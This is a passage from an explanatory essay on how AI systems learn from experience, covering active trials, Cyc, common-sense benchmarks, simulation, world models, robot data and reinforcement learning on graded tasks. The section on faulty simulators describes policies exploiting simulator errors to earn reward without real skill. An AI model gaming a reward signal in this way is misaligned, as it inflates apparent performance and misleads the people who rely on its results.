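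The order of the trials matters too. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), an agent that chose its actions to rule out as many candidate rules as possible identified a hidden rule in 11.2 steps on average, while an agent that acted at random took 14.7. The random agent never identified two of the five hidden rules within the allotted steps, because it rarely reached the conditions in which those rules showed an effect. Foster and colleagues describe a similar theoretical case in which one situation reveals the right policy, but the expert never visits it. DAgger doesn't visit it either, and only a learner that deliberately explores finds the right policy quickly.

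A broadly competent agent needs to know what its actions lead to. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals requiring several steps must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this to environments that are partly hidden or random. But *Dual-Frontier* (2026) shows that a model can be exact about everything an agent meets in use and still leave the effects of untried actions undetermined. More episodes of the same behaviour won't reveal those effects.

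Someone therefore has to act when the records contain no trial of the action that matters, or when they omit a common cause and no explanation or background knowledge makes up for the omission. It need not be the learner, which can read the result if another person runs the trial and records it.

A learner must act for itself when the information it lacks depends on its own behavior. Its errors lead to situations that nobody can list in advance, so it has to act to discover them, unless the demonstrations happen to cover them or the errors are too rare to matter. A small model that cannot copy its teacher's policy may also need advice about the situations it reaches. If a setting is new to everyone, the first learner to enter it has to experiment.

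The interaction need not be long. One trial is enough in Yu's construction, and Viano and colleagues note that OVI needs only one well-placed question to the expert in the environments where learners with fixed records fail. The time needed also depends on how long each trial takes to show its result, which for some decisions is years.

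## How much can be learned from other people's records?

Text and video record the results of an enormous number of other people's trials. But people mostly record what they find worth mentioning, which leaves out much of common sense. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat concluded that machines could not learn common sense by reading until people had written much of it down for them.

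### Writing common sense by hand

Lenat liked to tell how a computer program had diagnosed his Chevrolet with measles, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023). In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to supply the everyday knowledge such programs lacked. Lenat's *CYC* (1995) lists some of the entries. People have to be awake to eat. They can't remember events that have not happened yet. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. He thought that stating such facts would probably confuse or insult another person, so books leave the facts out.

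Cyc's staff found rules by looking for what writers leave unsaid because readers already know it. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers know that the head is the horse's, and if "roof" replaces "head", they know that the roof is the barn's. So Cyc needs rules saying that horses have heads and barns have roofs. A staff member would extend the first rule to all animals, add that an animal has one head and keeps it for life, and write all this in a logical language. Each rule holds by default and in certain contexts. For example, people can usually see each other's noses, but not in total darkness.

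Cyc answers questions by chaining rules together. For example, it can conclude that someone watching their daughter take her first step is smiling, because people love their children, a first step is an achievement, the achievements of loved ones make people happy, and happy people smile. People can inspect every inference, which is much harder with a neural network.

By 1995 the Cyc project had taken about a hundred person-years and produced roughly a million rules. By 2023 it had taken 2,000 person-years and, according to Liu's *Cyc*, produced 30 million rules at a cost of $200 million. That is about one rule for every eight minutes of work. Cycorp, the company behind the project, also tried larger teams, but they generally got less done overall.

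Lenat had expected the first million rules to form a critical mass, after which Cyc would learn much of the rest by reading, starting in the mid-1990s. Liu found no evidence of general intelligence after forty years, though Cyc did have narrower uses. For example, an early prototype checked databases for violations of common sense, such as an employee who had joined the company before being born. Cyc's general-purpose reasoner was so slow at working out the consequences of the rules that it timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and the team eventually switched it off. Cyc now relies on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners.

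### What a model learns by predicting words

Lenat used another example to argue that statistics about which words occur together could not replace such rules. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence," and in the same sentence with "advocated" in place of "feared," a reader has to know about police and demonstrators to tell who "they" are. Language models have since learned to answer such questions, and they started from only the statistics of text.

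An invented passage shows how this is possible: "Omar hid the cake in the garage because his daughter kept coming into the kitchen. On Saturday she blew out all seven candles." The pretraining penalty for the word "kitchen" is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. A model that has learned only that some noun comes next might give it a probability of one in 5,000, for a penalty of 8.5. A model that has learned that people come into rooms might give it 10%, for a penalty of 2.3. A model has to use the rest of the sentence to reach 60%, for a penalty of 0.5. It has to have learned that cakes are usually in kitchens, that people hide things from somebody, and that a hiding place works only if that person doesn't look there.

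Predicting the word "candles" depends on inferring Omar's plan. A cake that a father hides from his daughter is probably for her birthday, and "seven" is then probably her age. The passage states none of this, but Omar's behaviour makes little sense without it. The same is true of many other passages about wrapped presents and hidden letters. Training on each passage moves the model's weights slightly towards whatever helps predict all of them. A model can therefore learn a rule that writers leave unstated, because it needs the rule to predict what they do state.

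The penalty depends only on the probability the model assigns, not on how the model arrived at it. A model that has learned nothing about birthdays can still correctly guess "candles" after "cake" and "blew out". A correct prediction therefore doesn't show whether the model learned the rule or a simpler cue, and designers of common-sense tests have tried for years to tell the two apart.

### The tests that models passed

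The best-known attempt is the Winograd schema, which Hector Levesque proposed as a test for AI in 2010. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", the word "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" means the suitcase. The other words are the same in both versions, so any cue they contain suggests the same answer twice and is wrong once.

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, report that no program did much better than guessing at a contest in 2016, but in May 2019 a pretrained language model with some extra training on similar problems scored 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences. Another scored 90.1% that November. Davis had written most of the sentences himself, yet he and his co-authors concluded that solving them does not show common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had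 warned him in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one type of question. Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, controlled for surface cues and found that making models larger was not enough to reach human level.

Later tests use more varied questions. One question in *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) is whether to walk or drive to a rental agency across the street to return a rental car. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of eight models tested that March, got 80.3% of such questions right. Tang did not formally test people for comparison. The models averaged only 40% on questions where an object, like the car, has to be brought along. Tang thinks the models have the relevant fact but fail to use it, because walking is usually sensible for a short distance.

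The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?* raised a similar philosophical objection around 2021, arguing that common sense is mainly the ability to tell which facts matter. One could list facts about a coffee mug for ever, but when a draught blows through the window, the only one that matters is that the mug can hold down paper. Scores on trick questions rose from 39.7% for GPT-4o to 70.7% for GPT-5.4 on Tang's test, when they should have stayed low if systems that learn from records couldn't gain this ability. By September 2026, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% on a similar test, where people average 83.7%. The human figure comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each, so a lead of three points could easily be chance. Recent models have also practised with reinforcement learning, so learning from records doesn't explain all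 of the improvement.

A high score on one test is also weak evidence about other tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) compared 23 models' scores on four well-known common-sense tests with their scores on eight tasks that should need the same knowledge. The tests best predicted scores on two tasks, which involved people's false beliefs and the physical plausibility of events. They poorly predicted scores on others, such as recognising sarcasm. The models had at most 72 billion weights, so the result may not hold for the largest current models.

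### What models still fail to see

The largest remaining gap is in vision. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tests what people take in at a glance, such as who has authority in a room or whether a toddler is heading for the stairs. People passed 93.1% of the questions and GPT-6 Astra passed 53.6%. On the leaderboard kept by Scale Labs, which helped create the test, Gemini 4 Argon is slightly ahead of Astra at 55.4%. According to a Russian news report, *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), an analysis of over 8,500 wrong answers traced 94% to missed visual cues and 5% to faulty logic. Letting the models reason for longer did not help.

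Social perception shows a similar pattern. On *FriendBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell how familiar two people are with each other, the best models were as accurate as human raters. But adding video to the sound left the models' score unchanged at 66.7%, while people did make use of the video. Models also have trouble acting with others. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that they cooperate readily but coordinate poorly, and that larger models are not reliably better at it.

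Learning from video has not yet solved the problem. The Decoder's *New benchmark confirms AI video generators look stunning but still can't reason* describes a test of systems that continue a scene from a starting image. Google's Veo 3.1 produced polished footage of dominoes, but they did not fall as real ones do.

### A child's words and a child's eyes

Children need far fewer words than language models do. Estimates vary, but a child typically hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. BabyLM, a yearly competition, therefore limits each model's training data to 100 million words. DeepSeek-V4 was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which is very roughly 25 trillion words, or 250,000 times that limit.

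In the first BabyLM competition, in 2023, the best entries trained on about as many words as a child encounters, yet did about as well on tests of grammar as models trained on trillions of words. The second competition included a test of basic knowledge about objects and people, on which most entries did little better than guessing. A child's supply of words thus seems to be enough for learning grammar, but common sense takes either much more text or something that children get from another source.

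That source might be sight, and the head-camera project that Stinson mentions has since made a direct test possible. In *Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of video, about 1% of one child's waking hours, from a camera the child wore from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They trained a model on still frames and transcripts of what people were saying, about 37,500 utterances in all. Training made the network's internal codes for matching frames and words more alike, and those for mismatched frames and words less alike. People say "ball" in many different scenes, and a ball is often the main thing those scenes share.

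In the test, the model had to match a word to one of four pictures from the same child's recordings. Across 22 words, it was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, did only about five points better. With pictures of unfamiliar objects on plain backgrounds, the small model's accuracy fell to about 35%. A learner can begin to connect words with things by using a small part of someone else's childhood, without handling anything. But the test covered only the names of things, and the child had already chosen where to look.

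Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that children outdo machines because they take in so much visual data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves contain about two million fibres. In early 2024 he assumed that each fibre carries ten bytes per second, which gives a total of about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes, 50 times the text used to train a large language model at the time. In later talks he assumed one byte per second, which gives 10<sup>14</sup>. DeepSeek-V4's training text, at about three bytes per token, also comes to 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, so on the later assumption the child no longer has an advantage in the amount of data.

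Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives as many bytes as one who watches a family argument, and Qiu and colleagues found less learnable structure in images than in an equal amount of text. LeCun accepts that visual data is highly redundant, but he thinks redundancy is what lets a learner find patterns without a teacher. His argument is still a reason to use more video, which is also a record. People upload about 16,000 hours of it to YouTube every half hour. But a viewer cannot reach into the scene and change something, which matters for the causal reasons in the previous section.

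The main evidence that visual data is unnecessary comes from people who are blind from birth. They acquire common sense and know a good deal about how things look. In *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked blind and sighted adults to sort animals by features such as shape, skin texture and colour. The groups largely agreed about everything except colour, which is the feature sighted people find easiest to put into words, so the blind participants had probably not just memorised descriptions. They seemed to work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. This shows that a mind can infer much of what it cannot observe. But blind people also touch things, move around and talk with others, so their case shows that sight is not required without showing that text alone would be enough.

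### What practitioners do not write down

Some knowledge is missing from the records because the people who have it can't describe it or don't know they have it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. Common sense also goes unstated, because it is obvious, but it still affects what people write. A craftsman's feel for how hard to press may not affect the text at all.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied several British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. *The TEA Set* (1974) reports that no laboratory succeeded by using written sources alone, and that those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. One of the electrical leads had to be short, for example, and some builders got this right by copying the layout of a working laser. They did not know that the length mattered, so they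 could not have explained it in an article. A photograph might have recorded the short lead by accident, so video could capture some tacit knowledge that text does not.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested how far written advice takes beginners in a laboratory by randomly assigning 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with AI models as well. Only a handful of people in either group completed the core set of tasks, and the AI models made no significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but that could have been chance.

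The low completion rate fits Collins's account, since both groups had access to a great deal of written instruction, but it doesn't prove that a lack of tacit knowledge held them back. They may have needed more time or better advice, and no third group worked beside an experienced colleague for comparison. The models also date from mid-2025. Even with a perfect written answer, though, the person doing the work may not notice when a step has gone wrong, and an adviser who can't see the bench won't notice either.

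### Beyond what people know

Even complete records would contain only what people had found out. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argued that imitation can reproduce a wide range of human abilities but probably can't exceed them in many important fields. They write that new theorems and technologies lie outside existing human data. An AI that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one that had learned from people 300 years ago might have explained it in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by running experiments. A system that learns only from human thought couldn't discover which of its inherited assumptions are false.

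Human judges can impose the same limit. If experts score an agent's proposals before anyone tries them, the agent can't learn that an idea the experts dislike would have worked. Silver and Sutton therefore want agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, generated a hundred million more by practising with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

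A model can outperform every individual it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on chess games by players rated no higher than 1,000, and the model played at about 1,500. Weak players make different mistakes, so a model that always picks the most probable move avoids many of them. The improvement disappeared when the training games included players rated up to 1,500. Many people play far better than that, so the result doesn't show that a model can surpass what humans know.

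Records of nature are a stronger counterexample. AlphaFold, another Google DeepMind program, learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured, and then accurately predicted unmeasured structures without needing to run experiments of its own. Silver and Sutton's argument is mainly about imitating human thought, and it is weaker where people have recorded how nature behaves.

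Records can also contain a discovery that no one has noticed. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson found one set of medical papers reporting that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and another reporting that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, have unusually viscous blood. The two sets of papers hardly ever cited each other. From reading alone, Swanson suggested that fish oil might help these patients. Doctors still had to test this on patients, and in 1989 a small trial reported a benefit for those with the primary form of the disorder.

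## Can years of practice be packed into days by simulation?

If nobody has recorded the experience a learner needs, a simulator can sometimes generate it. A simulator saves calendar time because it can run faster than the world it imitates and because many copies of it can run at once. If 10,000 copies each run at ten times real speed, they produce 100,000 days of practice per day, or about 274 years. But each copy advances only ten simulated days in that time. If a decision's results take a year to appear, a copy needs over a month to reach them, however many other copies are running.

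### Thousands of years of chess, Dota and Rubik's Cube

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. A person playing hour-long games without a break would need about five thousand years to play that many. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, generated the games on 5,000 of Google's AI chips, each of which finished a game every 3.7 seconds on average. Each chip was therefore about a thousand times as fast as the person, and running 5,000 of them at once multiplied the number of games by another 5,000.

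AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Its network gives each move in a position a probability and predicts the result of the game. A search then uses the network to explore 800 lines of play, which usually leads to a better move than the network alone would. Training shifts the network's probabilities towards the search's choices and its prediction towards the actual result. The rules determine who won and the opponent improves along with the learner, so training doesn't have to wait for a human teacher. After four hours AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program. The fully trained version lost none of 100 games against it.

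OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, in a similar way. It practiced for about 45,000 years of game time over ten months, or 250 years per day of training, according to OpenAI (2019). Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the games ran at about half real speed, because the machines could then run slightly more than twice as many at once. All the compression therefore came from running many games in parallel. OpenAI says an earlier version in 2018 got 180 years of play a day from 128,000 processor cores. That is about what one game per core at half speed would yield.

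OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 characters, and hand-written rules chose which items to buy. OpenAI also spent several weeks training it on up to 25 characters, where it reached roughly the 95th percentile of players but was improving too slowly to reach professional level in time for the match. AlphaZero's skill was narrow too, since each board game required a separate copy trained from scratch.

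The third case involved a physical robot. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, gave a network about 13,000 years of simulated practice over several months. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, so the network had to learn only how to move the fingers. In ten trials on the real hand, the best version attempted a sequence of 26 face turns, the most that any cube needs. It got through 15 turns in six trials and all 26 in two. These results relied on sensors inside the cube. With cameras alone, it got through 15 turns in two trials and never completed all 26.

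Each of these systems went through years of simulated practice and learned a single skill. They count against Ana's belief that twenty years of experience must take twenty years, but they don't show that a learner can need less experience.

### When the simulator is wrong

AlphaZero and OpenAI Five practised in the real games, so they couldn't learn anything false about the rules. The robot hand practised in a simulator that only approximated the physical world. Reinforcement learning tends to exploit a simulator's errors, since an action can score well just because it is simulated incorrectly.

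A longer search in a faulty simulator can make the results look better without improving the skill. Suppose 1,000 ways of gripping a cube would each succeed half the time on the real hand, and the simulator's estimate of each grip's success rate has a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The grip that looks best will then appear to succeed about 66% of the time. With a million grips, the apparent success rate of the best one rises to about 74%, while its real rate is still 50%.

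Akkaya and colleagues used a simulator that lets solid objects sink slightly into each other when pressed together. A grip that relied on this would earn reward in the simulator but might drop the cube in reality. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, varying the simulator's settings from one practice run to the next. A grip that works at only one level of friction then fails in most runs and earns little reward. Researchers hope that a policy that works in thousands of different simulated worlds will also work in the real one.

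Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice of how much to vary each setting. Their program started with a single simulation matched to the real hand. It repeatedly tested the policy with one setting at the edge of its range, then widened the range if the policy did well and narrowed it if the policy did badly. By the end, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (9.8 on Earth) and the cube's width from 49 to 66 millimetres.

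They measured the effect on a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions. The table shows the average number of successes in a row, with a maximum of 50.

| Training | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longer and larger training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies did almost equally well in simulation, so their simulated results were a poor guide to how they would do on the real hand. With only ten real trials per policy the averages are rough, but the gap between 2.7 and 32 is too big to be due to chance. The network that estimated the cube's orientation from camera images showed the same problem. Without randomisation, its error was 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. Randomisation raised the error on simulated images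 slightly, to 6.5 degrees, but cut the error on real images to 7.8 degrees.

The hand learned, among other things, to adjust to its conditions. The network controlling it had a memory, and in simulated tests the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which took about four seconds. When the researchers wiped the memory partway through, the flips slowed down again. A second network, given only the contents of the memory, could predict with over 80% accuracy whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. The controlling network was apparently using its first few moves to gather information about the particular cube and hand.

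Randomisation can't do much about effects that the simulator leaves out. The roboticist Ken Goldberg thinks this is why simulation works for robots that fly, walk or do backflips but is unreliable for handling objects. Handling depends on shifting contacts, slight deformations and friction from microscopic roughness, all of which are hard to measure. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

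### Practising inside a prediction

When nobody can write an accurate simulator, a network may be able to learn one from recordings. Such a network, called a world model, predicts what the learner will see after each action. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned the video game Minecraft this way from 2,541 hours of video of people playing, with every key press and mouse movement recorded.

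The training had three stages. In the first, the network received recent frames, the player's action and a version of the next frame obscured by random noise, and it learned to remove the noise. A network that can do this can also generate the next frame from pure noise. In the second, it learned to imitate the players' actions and to predict when a task had succeeded.

In the third stage, the agent practised without the game. It started from a recorded moment and chose an action, the world model generated the next frame, and the agent chose again. The network estimated the reward for these imagined events, and the agent learned from those estimates by reinforcement learning. A penalty kept the agent close to the behaviour it had learned from the players. This probably also limited its chances to exploit the model's errors, which are likely to be worst in situations that no player recorded.

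Hafner and colleagues then tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long games. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of them and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent that only imitated the players, but started from Google's pretrained Gemma 3 model, made the pickaxe in 11%. Experienced players find a diamond in about 20 minutes on average, so Dreamer 4 was still far from competent at this task. But it was the first agent to find one without practising in the game. An earlier version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), found diamonds without human data, but it practised in the live game for up to 100 million steps.

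The world model simulates the game imperfectly. A person could complete 14 of 16 tasks inside it. But the model works from only the last 9.6 seconds of play, so it cannot keep track of what is in a chest that the player closed a minute ago. Items in the player's inventory also sometimes changed by themselves.

In one experiment, Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on all the video but gave it the key presses and mouse movements for only 100 hours. In predicting the results of actions, it still matched the accuracy of a model given all the key presses and mouse movements on one measure, and reached 85% of it on another. A learner may therefore need only a little experience with actions to make use of much more video.

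Developers of self-driving cars also want world models because recorded traffic cannot react to a simulated car. If the simulated car brakes where the real one did not, the car behind carries on as if nothing had happened. In November 2026 Nvidia and the Korean university KAIST presented a world model in which other traffic reacts to the car's manoeuvres (Dobler, 2026, *BirdDreams*). Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, adapted Google DeepMind's general world model Genie 3 to generate situations its cars had never encountered, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. Waymo (2026) reported that by February 2026 its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver and its software had driven billions of miles in simulation.

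Waymo's taxis still failed on real roads. In May 2026 Waymo recalled about 3,800 taxis over flooded roads, and in June it recalled 3,871 because some might enter closed construction zones at speed. *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), from the Chinese column 具身研习社, points out that neither hazard is unusual and that both must have been in the training. It suggests that no training set can cover every way familiar hazards combine with speed, traffic and temporary signs. The truck company Waabi relies even more on simulation, because its founder thinks collecting billions of miles of road data is impractical. Its trucks have been on Texas highways since 2023. According to Observer's *How Waabi's Raquel Urtasun Is Building One A.I. Brain to Drive Trucks* (2026), they still had safety drivers in September 2026, though Waabi planned to remove the drivers in 2027.

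### The dispute over robot data

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large vision-language model. Robots also need data that pairs camera images with motor commands. The largest such dataset he knew of in August 2025 contained about one year of experience, which people had collected by remotely operating robots through one task after another. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years.

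This figure is easy to dispute as a forecast, because the rate of data collection could change. A fleet of 10,000 robots working around the clock would collect 100,000 years of data in ten years. The figure also depends on the assumption that robots need as much data of their own as language models need text. Goldberg expects general-purpose robots eventually, and thinks that learning from data will surpass traditional engineering. He disagrees about the timing with people such as Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. According to The Robot Report, they expect the approach behind chatbots to produce humanoid factory workers, butlers and even surgeons within a few years.

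The optimists disagree about where the missing data will come from. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robots to be trained the way language models are, first by large-scale imitation and then by reinforcement learning, in traditional simulators built to match real scenes. This would require simulating contact accurately, which Goldberg considers an unsolved problem. Germanidis, in *Runway*, a sponsored essay about the video-model company he helps run, instead relies on video, which is nearly unlimited. Goldberg estimates that YouTube alone holds 35,000 years of video, but argues that nobody can recover precise finger movements from flat images.

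Some knowledge carries over from the internet to robots. In 2023, Google's RT-2 robot moved a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, although she wasn't in its robot data, according to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. Internet knowledge helps a robot know what to do, but helps less with how hard to grip. By 2026, motor skills were also carrying over to new tools and robots. Researchers taught a robot running the GEN-1.5 model to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When they replaced the brush with a banana, the robot laid the banana flat on the table and swept with it, according to LiYuan's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (2026). The company Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.7 model folded clothes with a pair of industrial arms after learning to fold only on much smaller robots. The model had already used the industrial arms for other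 tasks, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026).

The robotics company LiberAI (2026) trained one model on 2 million hours of web video and another on 10,000 hours of recordings from people wearing gloves that tracked their hands. After both had the same further training on robot data, the model trained on glove recordings did better. This supports Goldberg's doubts about ordinary video, but it also suggests that people can supply much of the missing data without operating a robot, and that good data can reduce the amount needed. LiberAI's full model, trained on over 2.2 million hours of human experience, succeeded in 36% of trials on 60 tasks that nobody had demonstrated to it on a robot, and in 10.5% of trials on the 20 hardest tasks.

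Goldberg proposes using traditional engineering to make robots reliable enough to put to work early, then letting them collect data on the job. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. It then used the data to improve the sorting and to teach its robots to stack packages. Ambi's robots accumulated experience more slowly than OpenAI Five did, but they handled real packages, so the data contain no simulator errors.

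Robots can also improve from their own attempts without retraining. In RoboArchitect, a system that researchers presented in October 2026, a coding model analyzes a robot's failed attempts and rewrites the control software around the robot's main model, whose weights stay the same. The coding model can change, for example, the order of movements or how the robot uses its cameras. According to Centrum.cz's *AI dokáže sama vylepšovat roboty*, average success rose from 9.7% to 43.3% in unfamiliar scenes and from 12.7% to 40.2% on new tasks, though the robots still failed more than half the time.

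## What does a model learn from practice on automatically graded tasks?

Chess suits machine practice because the rules determine who won. Much of mathematics and programming can also be graded automatically. A program can compare an answer with the known one, check a formal proof line by line, or run new software against a set of tests. Developers use such programs as graders in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which accounts for much of models' recent progress in both fields.

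As in DeepSeek's training, the model makes several attempts at each task and learns from how each attempt's score compares with the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, so a simple version of the method pushes the model towards each pass with a strength of 0.75 and away from each failure with a strength of 0.25. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds 1% of the time fails all eight attempts in 92% of groups, so this practice works best on tasks the model can already do sometimes.

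Developers also have to build the tasks. To teach a model to use banking websites, for example, they create an imitation site that covers almost every step a customer might take. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Scale AI, which sells such training material, said that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

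### The developers' bet

According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), the leading developers are betting that a model trained on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments will acquire general problem-solving skill. For example, it would be able to work on an open-ended task for weeks and cope with errors and ambiguity.

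Patel estimates that, during training, models need about a million times as much data as people do to learn the same thing. Supporters of the bet answer that developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of uses. In their view, the important measure is how quickly the finished model learns within a single session, which has improved with more reinforcement learning. Patel doubts that this will be enough, partly because this kind of practice requires tasks that thousands of copies of a model can replay from the same starting point, and much real-world work can't be replayed that way.

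### How much information is in a grade?

A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only if both results are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the average is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

When a model succeeds on 1% of its attempts, a pass provides 6.6 bits of information, while a failure provides only about 0.014 bits because it was almost certain. The average is 0.08 bits per attempt. If the task has one right answer and the model gives it a probability of 1%, a worked demonstration always provides the full 6.6 bits, about 80 times as much as an average attempt.

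The difference is far greater for a model that rarely succeeds. At a success rate of one in 100,000, a demonstration provides 16.6 bits and an average attempt less than a thousandth of a bit. Patel argued in 2025 that a model learning from grades alone would spend most of its training at success rates too low for attempts to provide much information, because each tenfold rise in the success rate takes roughly the same amount of computation.

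Attempts also take a lot of computation. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared how much information pretraining and reinforcement learning provide for the same computation. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each token in pretraining. Once the model can predict text fairly well, the figure is closer to three bits. In reinforcement learning, an attempt at a hard reasoning problem ran to more than 10,000 tokens and ended in one grade, which provided less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guessed that an attempt at the longest software tasks models could then manage took about a million tokens. He concluded that reinforcement learning offers between a thousandth and a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same computation. Patel wrote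 in the same year that a single graded attempt might take over a million times as much computation as a single pretraining example.

These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns that actual learning may fall well short of them in either kind of training. A grader can raise the limit by giving partial credit. Bits also differ in value. Many of the bits in a hasty discussion board comment specify its exact wording, which is of little use, whereas information about success or failure is nearly always relevant to the task.

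*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) expands that last point into a fuller reply. Its author initially accepted Ord's reasoning but could not reconcile it with results. Reinforcement learning often produces strong gains in as few as ten training steps, which pretraining practically never does. It also works better in practice than training a model to imitate its own successful attempts token by token, even though imitation gives the model a target at every token and should therefore improve it faster if bits per token were what mattered. The essay's explanation is that most of the many bits supplied by pretraining are irrelevant to any given task, while the few bits from a grade all concern success.

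The essay's explanation is openly speculative, but it also accounts for where the method fails. A few well-targeted bits of information are enough if the model can almost do the task already, but far too few for learning a language from scratch. Programs that learned Atari games through reinforcement learning alone needed enormous amounts of play because they had to learn everything from the grades, including how to interpret the screen. Developers of language models therefore often add a stage between pretraining and graded practice, in which the model predicts examples of the behaviour they want. This raises its success rate enough for the grades to be informative.

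### Does practice create ability or bring it out?

If graded practice can reinforce only what a model already does now and then, perhaps it adds no new ability. Researchers test this with a measure called pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. For a problem the model solves with probability *p*, it equals

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

so a model with a 1% chance per attempt has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Suppose a pretrained model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, and practice raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 15.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, it falls from 96% to 50%. The trained model is more reliable, but there is less that it can do.

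In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern on tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but their starting models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Given enough attempts, a starting model could solve almost every problem that its trained version could. Distillation from a stronger teacher, by contrast, did enable models to solve new problems.

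Lucky guesses over many attempts can't explain the whole result. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model that guesses at random has a 23% chance of hitting it within 256 attempts. But a random guess will hardly ever produce a working program, and Yue and colleagues also read some of the starting models' reasoning and found valid solutions.

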